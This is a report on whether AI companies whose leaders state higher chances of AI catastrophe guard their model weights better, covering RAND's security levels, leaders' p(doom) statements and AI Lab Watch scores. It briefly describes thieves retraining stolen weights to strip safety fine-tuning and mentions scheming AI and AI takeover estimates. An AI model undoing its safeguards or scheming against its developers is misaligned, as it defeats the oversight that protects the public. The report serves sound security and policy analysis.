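# Do AI companies whose leaders give higher estimates of catastrophe protect their models better?

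## Model weights, their theft and estimates of catastrophe

The weights of an AI model are the numbers set during its training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, has billions of weights, which determine most of what it can do. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the company that made it. Weight security means the measures taken to stop outsiders and employees from copying them.

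Leaders of several companies that train such models have also given public estimates of how likely AI is to end in catastrophe, and their estimates differ. Outside groups have graded the same companies, in some cases on how well they guard their weights. The question here is whether the companies with the most worried leaders also protect their models best.

### What a thief gets

Training a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the best of its time, takes a great deal of computing power, data and skilled work. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival who wanted to rebuild either model would need all of these inputs again, but a thief with the weights would need only chips to run the model and its architecture, the plan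 by which the weights fit together. RAND put the cost of running the model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word), and the thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

Stolen weights give an adversary "immediate, deployable capability", according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). A stolen research idea, by contrast, helps only a thief who has the computing power, data and engineers to use it.

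The thief can also get rid of the safeguards. Some of these run on the company's servers, which screen requests and answers, keep logs and cut off abusive accounts, so a stolen copy doesn't include them. Other safeguards are in the weights. After the main training run, developers train a model further on examples so that it declines, say, to help with a weapon. This safety fine-tuning changes the same numbers that the thief now holds, so the thief can train the model again and undo it. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) judged the loss of safeguards far worse than the loss of intellectual property. The company also cannot recall the copy. RAND noted that by 2024 at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had already leaked beyond recall.

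The theft of a weak model does mostly commercial damage. More capable models can do more harm when stolen, because the thief can run them without safeguards. Thiergart mentioned that someone had just used o3, an OpenAI model, to find a previously unknown vulnerability in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. A thief with a copy of such a model could search for more of these flaws with nobody watching. More capable models also attract more skilled thieves. Thiergart expected models that can do the work of highly competent people to be among the most valuable resources on earth, with correspondingly strong incentives to attack them.

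The size of a frontier model's weights helps the defender. They fill terabytes, so nobody can memorise them or pass them on in conversation, and *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, points out that smuggling them out unnoticed is hard. Most people who work with a model also don't need to read the file. RAND concentrated on weights partly for these reasons. It left out models whose developers have published the weights, since guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing.

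### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. They range from exploiting unpatched software and guessing passwords to bribery, planted job candidates and military takeover. RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by their people, time, money and prior access, and asked the experts how feasible each method was for each class. Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, is the protection that would probably keep out attackers in the class with the same number.

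| Attacker class | Roughly comparable to | Budget for the operation | Examples | Level that answers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| 2. Professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; skilled groups on low-priority jobs | SL2 |
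| 3. Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an employee with sensitive access | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled staff | SL3 |
| 4. Standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 specialists, a year, with state resources | Up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| 5. Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years, with methods years ahead of public knowledge | Up to $1 billion | A handful of operations | SL5 |

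The budgets rise a millionfold from the first row to the last. The third class combines two unlike groups, since a disgruntled researcher has little money but a great deal of access. RAND put them together because stopping either takes a similar investment. The definition is also more tentative at the highest level. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them.

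RAND set a benchmark for each level, listing minimum measures that include everything required at the levels below. The measures on staff access show how the levels differ. At SL2, the weights are stored only on servers, never on laptops, and the company logs sensitive access and tracks copies. An employee with the right permissions might still copy the file, and RAND says this level does not cover insiders. At SL3, the same employee has to use a software interface that makes the weights hard to copy, and sensitive steps may need a second person's approval. These restrictions also apply to a criminal who has taken over the employee's account. At SL5, the weights, except those in use for customers, are kept on a network with no connection to the outside world, and the rules on data transfer would stop even authorised staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room.

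Strong security in one place does not make up for a weakness elsewhere. If a less guarded copy of the weights exists, a thief can take it, however well the other copies are defended. A company's security level is therefore hard to judge from a few visible measures, and RAND described its benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed fundamentally about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an operation of the fifth class. A claim that a company has reached SL2 is therefore much better defined than a claim about SL4 or SL5.

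### What others have done with the scale

In 2024 RAND wrote that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible". RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presented a design for SL5 facilities that run trained models, and concluded that builders could start today with proven technologies. The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because the new design has limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company that serves the public over the internet and updates its models often could not simply move its operations into such a facility.

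Thiergart and Phil Reiner, who heads the Institute for Security and Technology, lead a group called the SL5 Task Force. In May 2025 it had about 40 members and aimed to give American AI companies the option of SL5 within three years. It has more than 50 participants, according to the institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, including decision-makers at AI companies, data-centre operators and chip providers. The levels are also on their way to becoming formal standards. The agenda for a July 2026 workshop of NIST, the US standards agency, had one talk on a "RAND SL3 Standard" and another on the Task Force's requirements for SL5 (NIST 2026). That month Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scheme to research ideas, with five parallel levels, so a company might aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its ideas.

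In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and working towards SL3, with some much lower and a few perhaps starting on SL4. She stressed that this was not public information. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic disputed this, saying that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. An informal estimate and two anonymous sources are weak evidence, but they roughly agree. If they are right, a scale with only five levels is too coarse to rank these two companies.

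### From a stated estimate to expected security

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, complained in the same coverage that AI companies' spending on cybersecurity does not match what they say about risk. Her complaint holds only if the two should match, which needs an argument.

People often use the informal term p(doom) for their probability that AI leads to human extinction or a comparable disaster. Speakers may differ on whether it includes a permanent loss of human control over the future, and on whether it covers only this century. Some company leaders have given no number, so from here on "stated estimate" means the probability a leader has given in public or, failing that, the leader's closest statement.

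The argument from a high estimate to good security goes like this:

1. The leader sincerely believes that an AI catastrophe is likely.
2. The leader believes that theft of the company's weights would make it likelier, for instance because the thief would strip the safeguards or develop the model further with less care.
3. Spending on security makes theft less likely.
4. The leader wants to avoid catastrophe enough to pay for that, and has the authority to do so.

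A leader who thinks catastrophe is more likely has reason to spend more on security. Among otherwise similar companies, those whose leaders give higher estimates should therefore have better security.

Suppose a security programme lowers the chance of theft by *s*, a theft would raise the chance of catastrophe by *d*, and the leader values the loss in a catastrophe at *L*. The programme is then worth *s* × *d* × *L* in catastrophe avoided. The leader's p(doom) affects this value only through *d*, so it matters only if people with a high p(doom) also think that a theft would add more to the danger. This would hold if, for example, everyone thought that theft raises the risk by the same proportion. If *p* is the chance of catastrophe without a theft and *k* is the proportion, then *d* = *k* × *p*, and a leader with ten times the estimate should value the programme ten times as much.

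All the numbers in this example are invented. Leader A puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent if the weights are not stolen, and leader B puts it at 2 per cent. Both think a theft would raise the risk by a tenth, to 22 per cent for A and 2.2 per cent for B. Both value the loss from a catastrophe at $1 trillion. A security programme costs $1 billion and would cut the chance of theft from 30 to 10 per cent.

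- For A, the programme is worth 0.20 × 0.02 × $1 trillion, or $4 billion.
- For B, it is worth 0.20 × 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $400 million.

A should buy the programme. B should not on these grounds alone, though ordinary commercial reasons for keeping trade secrets could still justify the purchase. The comparison does not depend on the value being a trillion dollars, since A's figure is ten times B's for any value they share. If the argument is right, ranking the companies by their leaders' estimates should give much the same order as ranking them by security.

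### Four scorecards

The second row needs a measure of security that covers several companies. Four scorecards, which are published comparisons that grade several AI companies by the same criteria, are relevant. AI Lab Watch is a website that scores companies on what they do to prevent extreme risks, with a separate score for protecting weights. Another scorecard is a study that grades companies' public conduct against the voluntary promises they made to the White House in 2023, which included protecting unreleased weights. SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates companies' safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and which safeguards it will then apply. The AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, gives companies letter grades in several areas of safety practice.

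## What the companies' leaders have said about the chance of catastrophe

The 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's Index covers nine companies. The heads of two of them, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI, have given numerical estimates of the chance that AI turns out badly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have signed a warning about extinction but have not given a number. The leaders of the other five companies have played down the danger, signed a call for a ban or kept quiet. Ranking the companies by their leaders' worry is therefore partly a matter of judgement.

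### Anthropic

Amodei gave his best-known figure on stage at a summit held by the news outlet Axios on 17 September 2025, when its chief executive, Jim VandeHei, asked him for his p(doom). Amodei replied "I really hate that term", then put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent and the chance that they go "really, really well" at 75. Axios' *Amodei on AI* explained p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei's words are broader and would also cover a permanent dictatorship that everybody survives. The two figures add up to 100, which leaves no probability for a middling future, so the 25 per cent looks more like a rough split than the result of a calculation.

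Earlier in 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* had reported his p(doom) as 10 to 25 per cent, without saying when or where he gave that estimate. The September figure may therefore be the top of an old range rather than a sign that he has become more worried.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies partly on how openly their leaders discuss extreme risks, instead attributes an estimate of roughly 25 per cent to *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay that Amodei published in January 2026. The essay contains no such estimate. Its only mention of 25 per cent is an assumed market share in a footnote about AI companies' revenue. Amodei wrote that he intended nothing in the essay to convey "certainty or even likelihood". He thought that misalignment, where an AI system acts on aims its developers did not intend, had "a measurable probability", but he rejected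 the view that first principles show it to be inevitable or even probable. He added that "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully. The Institute may have misattributed the figure from the Axios summit to the essay.

The outcomes Amodei fears in the essay include AI systems turning on humanity, individuals using AI to make biological weapons, and governments using it to seize power, with the Chinese Communist Party first on his list. A thief with a copy of the weights could help bring about either kind of misuse. He therefore has a more direct reason to guard weights than if he feared only what Anthropic's own systems might do.

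In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes him as saying that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong", provided that researchers used the time to make AI systems safer. He evidently thinks the risk depends a good deal on the pace of development, but he didn't give a new estimate of it in that remark.

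### xAI

Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014. In September 2023 he told US senators that there was "some chance – above zero – that AI will kill us all", and at a summit in Saudi Arabia in 2024 he put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10 to 20 per cent, according to the Future of Life Institute's collection of quotations. He did not define "goes bad", so the range may not be an estimate of extinction. Axios later reported the range as "as high as 20%" and described the outcome as AI destroying the world.

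In July 2025, after xAI released its model Grok 4, Musk said that AI would most likely be good, and that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it would not be, because he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". In 2026, at the trial of his lawsuit against Altman, he warned jurors that AI "could kill us all". His remark about being reconciled matters because the argument that worried leaders will protect their models better assumes that they will make sacrifices to reduce the danger, and a leader who is resigned to it may not.

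Musk has also said that in the long term AI will be in charge, "to be totally frank, not humans". That remark implies an estimate far above 20 per cent if p(doom) includes the loss of human control, though his estimate may well be below 20 per cent if the term means only extinction. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI's corporate communications don't discuss extreme risks, so the estimate is Musk's and not a company position.

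### OpenAI

In 2015 Altman said that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", and in 2023 he warned of "lights out for all of us". That year he, Amodei and Hassabis signed a statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (Royle, 2026) summarised it as a call to treat the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as nuclear war. The statement contains no probability, so someone who put the risk at 1 per cent could sign it as readily as someone who put it at 50 per cent.

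By 2025 Altman sounded milder. In his post *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that living through the arrival of very powerful AI would feel "impressive but manageable", and he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute judged that he had become "slightly more optimistic".

Sam Altman was still refusing to give a number in 2026. In July, he said that AI probably won't kill everyone but didn't rule it out, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026) reports that when an interviewer asked him in September whether the chance of extinction was 10 per cent, he answered that he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate. A day later, Scribner (2026), in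 *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*, quoted him as saying that AI progress could go "very badly" in two ways "that we must avoid". These remarks are less reassuring than his remarks in 2025, and they show that a leader can decline to give a percentage without dismissing the danger.

### Google DeepMind and Google

Hassabis has given no percentage either, though his signature on the 2023 statement implies a chance above zero. In 2025 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it was unclear "how controllable" superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would be. He has also compared AI to nuclear energy, since both can do good but could be "terribly destructive". In August 2026 Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer and another signatory, told *Fortune* that the chance is "not zero" and that anything beyond that "is just me guessing".

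Sundar Pichai, who runs DeepMind's parent company, Google, said on Fridman's podcast in 2025 that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high" but gave no figure. Online lists sometimes give his p(doom) as 10 per cent, which seems to be a mistake. According to Axios, that was Fridman's own estimate.

Pichai also said he was optimistic, because the higher the risk gets, the more likely humanity is to rally and prevent the catastrophe. His "pretty high" therefore refers to the risk before people respond, and his optimism to the risk that remains afterwards. Quoting only half of the answer could make him sound like a pessimist or an optimist. At the Paris AI summit earlier that year, he had said that "the biggest risk could be missing out".

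### Meta

The Future of Life Institute regards Mark Zuckerberg and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until November 2025, as the people at major companies who most strongly oppose the case for existential risk. LeCun called the worry "complete B.S.". Zuckerberg has been more measured. In a 2024 podcast interview, he called deception by AI systems one of the "longer-term theoretical risks" and said Meta focused more on risks it could already see. He thought the concern about biological weapons made "a lot of sense".

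He said that "an untrustworthy actor having the super strong AI", such as a hostile government, kept him up at night. Such an actor could get it by stealing the weights. A leader can therefore think extinction unlikely and still have a strong reason to protect the company's models, which makes it harder to predict security from p(doom) alone.

By contrast, Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's superintelligence work, warned before he joined that rogue actors could use AI to engineer bioweapons and hack critical infrastructure. He made the warning in a 2025 paper with Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt, which also called superintelligence "inescapably a matter of national security". The Institute has seen more emphasis on catastrophic risk at Meta since the leadership changed. In 2026 Wang also made a commercial case for care, arguing that people won't trust Meta with a personal AI if it isn't responsible.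 The Institute quotes no probability of catastrophe from either man.

### Mistral, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba

Arthur Mensch, who heads the French company Mistral, said in February 2026 that warnings about extreme risks were often "distraction tactics". He believes that some large companies use them to win regulations that would shut out smaller rivals. He had earlier called the debate about existential risk "ill defined" and said it had little scientific evidence behind it. The near-term danger he takes most seriously is AI's influence on how people think and vote.

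In October 2025 Zhang Peng of the Chinese company Z.ai went further than most Western leaders by signing the Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be developed safely. His signature shows serious concern, but we can't infer a probability from it, because someone who thought the chance of disaster was 2 per cent might still want a ban, given what is at stake.

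Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, rarely speaks in public, and the Institute cites a Reuters report that Beijing told the company not to talk to the media without approval. DeepSeek researcher Chen Deli said at a conference in 2025 that he was pessimistic about AI's effect on society, but he was talking about job losses. Alibaba's leaders rarely discuss extreme risks. Leaders' silence is poor evidence of what they believe when they may need government approval to speak.

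### Why the numbers are hard to compare

Two other people inside the companies gave estimates in autumn 2026. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, accused the leading developers of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*). In November Paul Christiano, who had joined OpenAI's board two months earlier, gave two estimates in a lecture. Wilkins (2026) quotes both in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*.

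| Speaker | Figure | Outcome | Time limit | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | None given |
| Musk, 2024 | 10–20% | AI "goes bad" | None given | None given |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Over 10% | Human extinction | Ten years | None given |
| Christiano, 2026 | "Something like a coin flip" | AI takeover | None given | Developers build AI as fast as they can |
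| Christiano, 2026 | "Maybe 20 percent" | Misaligned AI kills or enslaves people, or otherwise ends normal life | One year | None given |

No two rows describe the same event, so Hubinger's figure and Amodei's may not conflict. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* points out that some people count the collapse of civilisation as "doom", as well as extinction and the loss of human control. Extinction is the narrowest of these, so a person's estimate for it should be no higher than their estimate for any outcome that includes it.

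The time limit makes a large difference too. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10 per cent in every decade. The chance of surviving three decades is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent, which leaves a risk of 27 per cent. Hubinger's "over 10 per cent" in ten years and Amodei's 25 per cent with no time limit could therefore express much the same view, even if both men meant extinction. Someone who expects the risk to be concentrated in the next few years, rather than constant, would get a different total.

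Christiano's 50 per cent estimate of a takeover applies only if developers take the fastest route. An overall estimate would also require his probability that they will take it and his estimate of the risk if they don't. If, to use invented figures, the chance of the fast route were 30 per cent and the risk on any slower route were 10 per cent, the overall chance of a takeover would be 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 10, or 22 per cent. In that case, quoting the 50 per cent without its condition would more than double the overall estimate.

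Leaders of the same company can also hold very different views. At OpenAI, Altman won't give a number, while a board member gives two alarming ones. The chief executive's view is probably the best one to use for a question about security budgets, because the chief executive has the most say over spending. This rule is harder to apply to Google, where Hassabis runs the laboratory and Pichai runs the company that owns it.

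The figures are judgements rather than measurements. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10 to 20 per cent, told CNN that anyone giving such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". According to Axios, people inside AI laboratories can use 10 per cent as shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* warns against comparing estimates directly because their definitions, conditions and time limits differ, and it marks people who lead or co-founded frontier AI companies as having a conflict of interest. Critics question the motives behind such statements. Some read Hubinger's post as marketing for Anthropic shortly before its stock-market listing, and Mensch sees lobbying. A leader might also play down the danger to avoid frightening investors.

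### An ordering of five companies

Despite these problems, the statements are enough to roughly rank five companies by their leaders' estimates. A later section uses this ranking to test whether higher estimates go with better scores.

| Place | Company | Statement that decides it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthropic | Amodei: 25% | Number |
| 2 | xAI | Musk: 10–20% | Number |
| 3 (tied) | OpenAI | Altman: no number; signed the 2023 statement | Judgement |
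| 3 (tied) | Google DeepMind | Hassabis: no number; signed the 2023 statement | Judgement |
| 5 | Meta | Zuckerberg: existential risk is theoretical and long-term | Judgement |

Only the order of the first two is based on numbers, and those numbers are close. Amodei gave a single figure, but his earlier range of 10 to 25 per cent includes all of Musk's range and extends only five points above it. Both men were also vague about what outcome they meant.

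The ordering is based on what leaders have stated. xAI ranks above OpenAI and Google DeepMind because an estimate of 10 to 20 per cent is a stronger statement than a signature that implies only some chance above zero. Altman or Hassabis might privately think the risk is higher than 20 per cent, so the ordering may not match what the leaders believe.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind are tied because the case for ranking one above the other is weak. Both chief executives have warned of extreme risks, and in 2026 both supported the option of pausing development if their competitors also paused. Giving weight to Christiano would move OpenAI up, perhaps to the top. Pichai's remarks could move Google up or down.

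Meta comes last because, of the five companies' leaders, Zuckerberg has expressed the least worry about existential risk. Wang's earlier warnings make this less clear than it was in 2024, but Zuckerberg still runs the company. Mensch's remarks would put Mistral beside Meta or below it. There is no sound basis for ranking Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba, because someone with almost any estimate could sign a call for a ban, and leaders who have said nothing may still have an estimate.

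## AI Lab Watch and its score for protecting weights

Zach Stein-Perlman launched the website AI Lab Watch on 30 April 2024. It listed actions that AI companies could take to make extreme risks less likely, and graded the leading companies on them. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, described the project as unfunded, unaffiliated and "just me". He had hoped for public attention, but concluded a few weeks before the launch that he wouldn't get it. He published largely to find out whether to continue the project. He thought that a scorecard for the general public would need a credible organisation behind it, and experts who scored by a set procedure.

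In May 2025 he replaced the scorecard with a new one and wrote in *I made a new safety scorecard* (2025) that he had redone the content from scratch. He has not maintained it since September 2025. The scores below therefore record what companies had made public by mid-2025 and can't show how secure any company is today.

### From public information to a percentage

The 2025 version of AI Lab Watch covered Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek. Stein-Perlman wrote criteria for what a company should do, grouped them into seven categories, and used public information to score the companies on them. Each criterion had a weight within its category, and each category had a weight in the overall score. The table gives the category weights and the range of scores on 13 July 2025.

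| Category | Weight in overall score | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing whether models are dangerous | 27% | 44% (Anthropic) | 0% |
| Preventing harm from models that scheme against their developers | 21% | 8% (Google DeepMind) | 2% |
| Doing and supporting safety research | 14% | 68% (Anthropic) | 0% |
| Preventing misuse by customers | 12% | 12% (Anthropic) | 0% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 5% (Google DeepMind) | 0% |
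| Sharing information about risks | 8% | 35% (Anthropic) | 0% |
| Planning for dangerous capabilities | 6% | 26% (Google DeepMind) | 0% |

Stein-Perlman weighted each category by how important he thought it currently was for safety and by how much the criteria revealed about it. A category could therefore get a low weight because outsiders can't see much of what matters, and this may have happened to security. Security had the same weight as preventing misuse by customers, yet in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025) he called security more important and much harder. So the 12 per cent weight is a poor guide to how much he thought security mattered.

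### What the security category demanded

To do well in the category, called "Prep for extreme security", a company had to prepare to protect both its weights and its code from any thief, including the most capable states when theft is a top priority for them. It had to be ready before AI greatly speeds up research and development. RAND calls this level of security SL5.

The deadline depends on what AI can do and has no date. In *AI companies aren't planning to secure critical model weights* (2025), Stein-Perlman explained that he meant AI systems that would help an AI company as much as making all its employees work ten times faster. He expected such systems to speed up AI progress only about threefold, because progress depends more on computing power than on labour. He argued that if a rival could steal these systems immediately, their developer could not put much effort into safety without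 being overtaken.

He did not think that companies needed this level of protection yet, but he wanted them to be able to turn on SL5 quickly later. The category is about preparation because a company has to plan the buildings and hardware for SL5 years ahead. His impression from talking to security specialists was that doing the work in less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive.

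The category gave little or no credit for ordinary good security. OpenAI scored zero, even though Stein-Perlman guessed in August 2025 that the company was slightly above SL2, the level that should keep out a capable professional hacker.

One reader of the 2024 version objected to giving companies credit for plans. He thought a company should have to demonstrate that its weights were secure, and he could not think of a fully convincing way to show that it merely had the capacity to secure them. As a partial demonstration, he suggested that a company set up a server for running models and show that well-funded professional testers could not break into it. His objection is reasonable, since a company can publish a plan and never carry it out. But a scorecard that counted only finished SL5 protection would have given every company zero, with no credit for the slow early work that Stein-Perlman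 wanted to encourage.

A low score in this category is also weaker evidence of indifference than it may seem. Stein-Perlman thought SL5 would slow a company's research and make it less competitive if it acted alone. He thought even a company focused on safety shouldn't adopt SL5 unilaterally, partly because less careful rivals would put it under pressure. A chief executive who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 per cent could accept this reasoning and decide against SL5 for the sake of safety. But this is a better excuse for not operating at SL5 than for not preparing for it, because a company that prepares could adopt SL5 once all the leading companies agree to do so together.

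### The scores

Two of the seven companies scored above zero for security. Security makes up 12 per cent of the overall score, and the last column below shows how many percentage points it added for each company.

| Company | Overall score, July 2025 | Security score | Points that security added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 27% | 3% | 0.36 |
| Google DeepMind | 21% | 5% | 0.60 |
| OpenAI | 17% | 0% | 0 |
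| Meta | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| xAI | 3% | 0% | 0 |
| Microsoft | 3% | 0% | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1% | 0% | 0 |

Anthropic's overall score later rose to 28 per cent, but the security scores stayed the same, so security contributed only about 0.4 of those 28 points. In July, assessing dangerous capabilities had contributed about 11.9 points and safety research about 9.5, together more than three-quarters of Anthropic's score.

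The companies would have ranked in the same order if Stein-Perlman had dropped the security category. Google DeepMind would have needed a security score of nearly 60 per cent, rather than 5, to match Anthropic's overall score. Anthropic's first place on AI Lab Watch is therefore almost no evidence of how well it guards its weights, and it came second in the only category that concerned weights.

### Why a two-point gap cannot carry a ranking

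The security scores show a floor effect. This happens when a test is so hard that nearly everyone scores close to zero, so the results can't be used to distinguish between them. If seven schoolchildren took a university maths exam and five scored zero, their marks would not show which of the five was best at school algebra.

A competent professional hacker could probably steal the weights of a company at SL1, while a company at SL3 could probably keep out a criminal syndicate. Both can score zero if neither has started to prepare for SL5, although the difference between them matters a great deal to anyone worried about theft in the next year. If most frontier companies were between SL2 and SL3 in mid-2025, as Thiergart estimated, a test of readiness for SL5 was bound to give them similar scores at the bottom of its scale.

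OpenAI and xAI also had the same score, although Stein-Perlman regarded their security as different. He put OpenAI slightly above SL2. In August 2025 xAI said its security could stop a motivated thief who was not working for a state, but he found this "very implausible" and saw little reason to expect xAI to be more secure than its competitors.

The zeros for Meta and DeepSeek are even harder to interpret, because both companies had published the weights of their best-known models. Their scores reflect only whether they were preparing to keep future models secret, and a company that plans to continue publishing its weights has little reason to make such preparations.

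The seven companies form 21 pairs. Ten pairs are tied on the security score because five companies scored zero. Another ten pair Google DeepMind or Anthropic with a company that scored zero, with gaps of 5 or 3 points out of 100. In the last pair, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are 2 points apart.

A gap that small could come from a single judgement. If one criterion carried a fifth of the category's weight (an invented figure), giving a company 10 per cent on it instead of zero would raise its security score by 2 points. A slightly more generous reading of one published policy could then have put Anthropic level with Google DeepMind.

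Stein-Perlman's own guesses about current security don't follow the order of the scores either. In August he found Google DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2 entirely credible. If SL2 was its actual level, Google DeepMind was about as secure as OpenAI or slightly less so, yet the scorecard had Google DeepMind first and OpenAI on zero. The two assessments are compatible, since a company can be ahead in preparing for SL5 without being ahead today, and Google DeepMind may have been more secure than it claimed. But it would be risky to read the category as a ranking of present security.

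The scores are much better evidence about the companies as a group. Even if Stein-Perlman had doubled every security score, the highest would have been 10 per cent. His small judgement calls could not have changed the conclusion that, as far as the public could tell in mid-2025, none of the seven had done much to prepare for the most capable attackers.

### How far the author trusted his numbers

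Stein-Perlman warned on the site that the scores and weightings were "largely judgment calls", and that he endorsed "the words more than the numbers". He repeated the warning in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025), which announced the rebuilt version, saying he mostly saw the site as a collection of information. One reader asked why it then had so many numbers. He replied that they were much better than nothing and carried "a lot of real info" that a more cautious presentation would lose. A member of the design team added that the numbers helped visitors find the interesting parts of what would otherwise be a huge amount of prose.

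Another reader thought it silly to base a score on guesswork and asked what 100 per cent, or 37, would mean. A company with full marks on every criterion would score 100 per cent, but it could still be unsafe because, as Stein-Perlman acknowledged, the criteria were not exhaustive and some important things were hard to measure.

His defence of the numbers is convincing where the companies' scores are far apart. Anthropic scored 68 per cent for safety research and xAI scored zero, and no reasonable change of judgement would reverse that order. The defence is much weaker for security, where all the scores are within 5 points of each other.

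Stein-Perlman's scores also depended on which companies replied to him. In May 2024 he published *Questions for labs*, which listed questions, some about security, that he had sent to several companies a week earlier. He had received almost nothing back, though he stressed that he had not tried hard to get answers and was not trying to shame anyone. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic then sent corrections and clarified a couple of the company's existing policies. His reply included two facts that had not been public, and Stein-Perlman raised Anthropic's overall score from 45 to 48 per cent. No other company had sent him substantive corrections by then.

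Anthropic's score fell from 48 per cent in 2024 to 27 per cent in July 2025, but Stein-Perlman had rewritten the scorecard in between, so the fall is not evidence that Anthropic became less careful.

### The 2024 version and Google's security

The first version seems to have ranked the companies differently on security. Dan H, a commenter from the Center for AI Safety, said its security scores looked "backward". He argued that large technology companies had spent years learning to protect valuable assets, partly because their cloud businesses depend on it, while Anthropic and OpenAI were start-ups. This implies that the start-ups had scored higher than at least some of the large companies. In the 2025 version, Google DeepMind came first, but Microsoft, which also runs a large cloud business, scored zero.

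He made a similar point under the launch announcement, writing that, to his understanding, Google had better information security than OpenAI and Anthropic. Stein-Perlman answered, "I share this impression," but said it is hard to capture the quality of a company's security with objective criteria based on public information. His published scores might therefore miss real strengths in Google's security. He had put disclaimers about this difficulty in several places on the site, including the homepage.

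He then asked for criteria that would capture what Google did well. Dan H mentioned that Google used YubiKeys, small hardware devices that employees need to log in, so a stolen password is not enough. He said other companies did not reliably do even that, and he wasn't sure what a good checklist would look like.

This exchange is Stein-Perlman's most direct comparison in 2024 of the companies' actual security, but it rests on two people's impressions. Both thought Google had an advantage because of its experience, which is unrelated to how worried its leaders are about AI. Google DeepMind's first place in 2025 does not independently confirm their view, because Stein-Perlman already believed Google was ahead when he made the judgement calls behind the later scores.

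## The study of promises made to the White House

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments on AI from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Among other things, they agreed to treat model weights as core intellectual property, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed that September, and Apple in July 2024. xAI, Mistral, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign.

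Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 signers on what they had published about keeping these promises. They asked whether a company had published evidence of any protection specifically for its weights. This standard was much easier to meet than Stein-Perlman's, which was whether companies were preparing to keep out the most capable states.

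### Three points for protecting weights

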